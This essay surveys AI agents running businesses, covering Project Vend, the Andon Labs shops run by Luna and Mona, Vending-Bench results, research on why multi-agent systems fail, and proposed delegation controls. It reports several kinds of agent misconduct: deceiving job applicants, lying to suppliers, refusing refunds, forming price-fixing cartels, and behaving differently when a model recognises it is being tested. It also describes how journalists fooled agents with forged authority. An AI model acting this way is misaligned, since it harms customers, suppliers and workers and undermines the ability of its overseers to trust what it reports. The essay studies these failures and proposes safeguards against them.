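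Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the experiment, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and could collect payment before placing an order. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. This made its prices higher and its delivery estimates longer, but more realistic.

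The agent was still easy to fool. It was ready to agree on a price for a large onion purchase months in advance, until a colleague pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire the employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for its new supervising agent, a customer persuaded it that an employee called Mihir had won, and it announced that Mihir was now the real chief executive.

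Claudius failed its operator to the benefit of its customers, Anthropic's staff, who mostly only had to ask for what they wanted. This is participant gaming by conversation. JPMorgan's traders, by contrast, had to study a payment formula to exploit California's power market.

### A boss built from the same model

The supervising agent, a chief executive named Seymour Cash, set sales targets for Claudius, which needed Cash's approval for financial decisions. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half. But Cash refused just over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, while a discount usually costs only part of it. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's supervision.

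Cash's arithmetic wasn't reliable either. One of its messages gave a revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, which should have been $12,350.80. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

Anthropic's explanation is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots. A bad deal gets through only if both agents accept it:

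$$P(\text{bad deal gets through}) = P(W)\,P(S \mid W)$$

Here $W$ means that the worker agent accepts the deal, and $S$ means that the supervisor accepts it. Suppose customers propose 100 bad deals, and each agent on its own would accept 20 of them. If the agents' mistakes were unrelated, about 4 deals would get past both. If both agents would accept the same 20, all 20 get through, and the supervisor adds cost without blocking any of them.

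Wall Street Journal reporters who took over a copy of the shop deceived both agents. By the newspaper's account, one reporter presented forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority, and the agents accepted them and went back to giving things away. A supervisor built from a different model might have rejected the minutes, but a simpler fix would have been to stop either agent from accepting changes of authority in a chat.

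Anthropic had more success with a third agent, Clothius, which designed and ordered custom clothing and souvenirs. Many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic credits this partly to a clear division of work, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

Subordinate agents seem to respect a hierarchy. In one of Andon Labs' deployments, two operations agents worked under a CEO agent for months, and neither ever tried to overrule or get around it. But when customers wanted refunds and nobody at Andon Labs had answered for half an hour, the CEO agent wrote page after page of capitalized warnings about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless tasks. A fixed message telling customers that refunds might take until the next day would have been a better fallback.

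### An AI hires and manages staff

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and the goal of making a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose the stock, prices and opening hours. It also posted job adverts, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

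Luna chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that disclosure would make them harder to hire, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' own account. Metodo Viral reports that it confirmed this only when an applicant asked. The goal of finding staff was enough to produce this concealment without an engineer writing a rule for it. One of the two hires, Felix, told reporters that he had been wary of AI recruitment scams and was "a little jarred" after the interview, according to Moneywise. Applicants have an interest in knowing who would be giving them orders, so the agent served its operator at their expense.

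Luna's other false statements look more like confusion. It told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it didn't, and claimed to have signed the lease. It also tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's list of countries. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* notes that Luna's phone voice runs on a cheaper model that gets confused more easily.

Luna also monitors its staff through security cameras. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classes the shop as an AI incident on the grounds that Luna's lies to people and surveillance of workers directly harmed their rights. The entry's explanation is AI-generated, though, and the workers seem to have had less trouble with surveillance than with poor instructions. Felix told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run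 Store* (2026), that Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He sometimes ignores its requests to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He still called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

That flexibility could go too far. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna answered lateness with "no worries", granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, offered to lend an employee money and nearly broke labour law. It could do much of this without permission. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna gives schedule changes as an example of a decision no human approved first.

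People at Andon Labs played a large part in the firing of a worker that headlines in August 2026 attributed to Luna. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. It gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to look up its policy and reconsider whether the worker was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

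The case is a weak test of human review because the evidence against the worker was strong and the reviewers had started the process themselves. A better test would be whether reviewers notice an unfair recommendation that Luna reached on its own.

Andon Labs formally employs everyone in the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, so the company bears most of the cost of Luna's mistakes. By September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. If the shop kept losing $8,000 a month, the rest would run out about a year into the three-year lease, though some of the early spending must have gone to setting up the shop.

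An agent called Mona has had similar trouble managing a café in Stockholm. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. Because fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. By mid-May the café had spent most of its budget of about $21,000 and taken in $5,700.

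A local reporter, Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs. That is a little harsh, since the company publishes many embarrassing failures, but it does have a product to sell. In September it opened a waiting list for outsiders to use Pion, the platform behind the shop, which gives agents access to email, phone and banking. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. Other employers who use Pion may not give their staff the guarantees that Luna's staff have.

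### Told to maximize profit

Agents have behaved much more ruthlessly in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The model starts with $500 and has to find suppliers and bargain with them by email. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. The model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance.

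Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with its rivals, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Fable 5, a later Claude model, planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

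A simple example shows why an agent might form a cartel and then betray it. Two machines sell cans that cost them $1 each:

| Prices | Cans sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.50 | 50 each | $25 each |
| Both charge $2.50 | 40 each | $60 each |
| One charges $2.40, the other $2.50 | 80 and 0 | $112 and $0 |

Both sellers gain from agreeing to charge $2.50 a can, and each then gains more by secretly undercutting the other. Customers lose because they pay $200 for 80 cans instead of $150 for 100. Tests in the summer of 2026 followed this pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol broke two agreements, Kimi K3 broke one, and Claude Opus 5 broke eleven.

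A real company might not want the extra profit from such an agent. Price-fixing harms customers, and because it is a crime in the United States, it also exposes the agent's operator to prosecution.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has results for the newer models. Each balance below is an average over several runs:

| Model | Final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
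| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, made hiding duplicate shipments a policy, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about thirty times |

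The most profitable model never lied, so high profits in this test don't require deceit. Honesty may still reduce profits for a model of a given ability. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* summarizes that model's results in its full title as "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, and it no longer lied about refunds.

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This standard is sensible because models often misremember prices. In one clear case, Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched the fake price. Dispatch optimizers can't persuade suppliers to lower their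 prices this way, though they can exploit the prices they are offered.

### What a simulated business can predict

These tests show that current models sometimes lie and collude when they are strongly instructed to make money and nobody intervenes. The tests don't establish how often a model would do so in a real business, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* also cautions.

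Small differences between models may not mean much either. Opus 5's average has a margin of error of about $2,100, which is more than its lead over Opus 5.5. The final balance also leaves out the cost of running the model, which for a simulated year is $810 with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

A harder problem is that the newest models can tell when they are being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench and recalled details from its paper, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It suspected that supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints were traps, and it was partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands. It placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and came twelfth. A business owner can learn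 little from that result about how well Fable 5.2 would run a real shop.

This awareness can also change how honestly a model behaves. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57 and 53 percent). peralice tested only one task over a couple of days and calls the work very tentative. Anthropic's own audit found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts from the related Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse.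 A model that suspects a test might behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or lie more freely because it assumes that the suppliers aren't real.

Success in the simulation also hasn't carried over to real markets. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in late 2026, lets models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google invent businesses and run them with real money. The 15 businesses it lists, which sell things like funeral programmes and Christmas novelties, had made 12 sales in total. All 15 had lost money, about $2,700 altogether. Most new businesses start with a loss, so these figures are only an early indication. But real customers can ignore a website completely, whereas Vending-Bench's simulated customers buy according to a formula.

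Andon Labs could compare simulated with real behavior by applying its definition of a lie to the emails that Luna and Mona have sent to real suppliers. If a model lies in one in ten negotiations in the simulation but one in a hundred in the shop, others would know how much to lower the simulated rate when estimating how often it lies in practice.

### Why teams of agents fail

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues collected more than 1,600 records of agent teams working on programming, mathematics and general tasks, using seven popular systems. Human experts identified 14 types of failure in a sample, and a language model then labelled the remaining records.

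| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | 44% | Repeating finished steps (16%), not recognising when to stop (12%), ignoring the task's requirements (12%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against their own stated reasoning (13%), drifting off the task (7%), not asking for clarification (7%) |
| Checking | 24% | Checking wrongly (9%), checking too little or not at all (8%), stopping too early (6%) |

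The models in this research are now old, so the share of each failure type has probably changed. The types still fit the later shop experiments, in which Cash and Claudius kept talking when they should have stopped, and Luna didn't follow a requirement it had written itself.

Errors also build up over a long job. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never notices a mistake, it completes 100 steps without an error only about 37 percent of the time ($0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$). If a check catches and repairs nine errors out of ten, the figure rises to about 90 percent. Good checks at each step are therefore better than one inspection at the end, when it may be too late to undo a purchase.

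A central agent can supply such checks, but teams of agents do worse than a single agent on some tasks. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, which researchers from Google and MIT released in December 2025, compared single agents with several kinds of team across 180 set-ups. Agents working independently amplified errors about 17-fold, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them about 4-fold. A centrally coordinated team did about 81 percent better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. An operator should therefore ask whether a job can be divided before adding agents to it.

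### Who may hand what to whom

Claudius accepted a claim in a chat that Mihir was its chief executive. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes digital credentials that state which person an agent acts for and what it may do. Other software can verify these credentials without relying on what the agent or a customer claims. They would protect against forged board minutes, but a customer with a valid identity could still persuade an agent to agree to a terrible price.

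Spending limits deal with part of that problem, as long as they apply to the whole team. Suppose a lead agent may spend $1,000 and gives each of five helpers the same limit. Every helper can obey its limit while the team spends $5,000. If the lead agent has a budget $B$, keeps $b_0$ for itself and gives helper $k$ an amount $b_k$, the payment system has to enforce

$$b_0 + \sum_k b_k \le B$$

and do the same whenever a helper passes money further down. The same principle applies to permissions. An agent that may not hire people shouldn't be able to create a helper that may.

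*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that an agent should keep splitting a job until each part has a result that somebody can verify, and only then hand the parts over. "Improve staff morale" fails this test, whereas "propose a schedule that gives everyone two days off and keeps the shop open" passes it. However, the rule favours what is easy to verify, so it can recreate the proxy problem that Amazon's pickers face with items per hour.

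OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023) recommends human approval for the most consequential actions and a reliable way to shut an agent down. Applied to a shop like Luna's, these ideas might lead to something like this:

| Job | Who may order it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Restock a product that sells | Any purchasing agent | Spending limit in the payment system |
| Sell below cost | Lead agent | Software blocks the sale until a person approves it |
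| Change a shift | Lead agent | Software rejects schedules that break labour law or close the shop |
| Dismiss a worker | A person | The worker gets a hearing first |

Approvals take time, and a busy agent could generate far more requests than a manager can read, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco. Ordinary software therefore has to do most of the checks, leaving people to handle only rare and serious decisions.

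Most of these proposals cover what an agent may do, and fewer cover what it may say. An agent can email a supplier an invented price without exceeding a budget or needing special permission. Some such lies would be easy to catch because the true figure is in the company's own records. A short program could compare every price in an outgoing email with the latest invoices and hold back any message that doesn't match. This check would have stopped Opus 5.5's claim that it was paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35.
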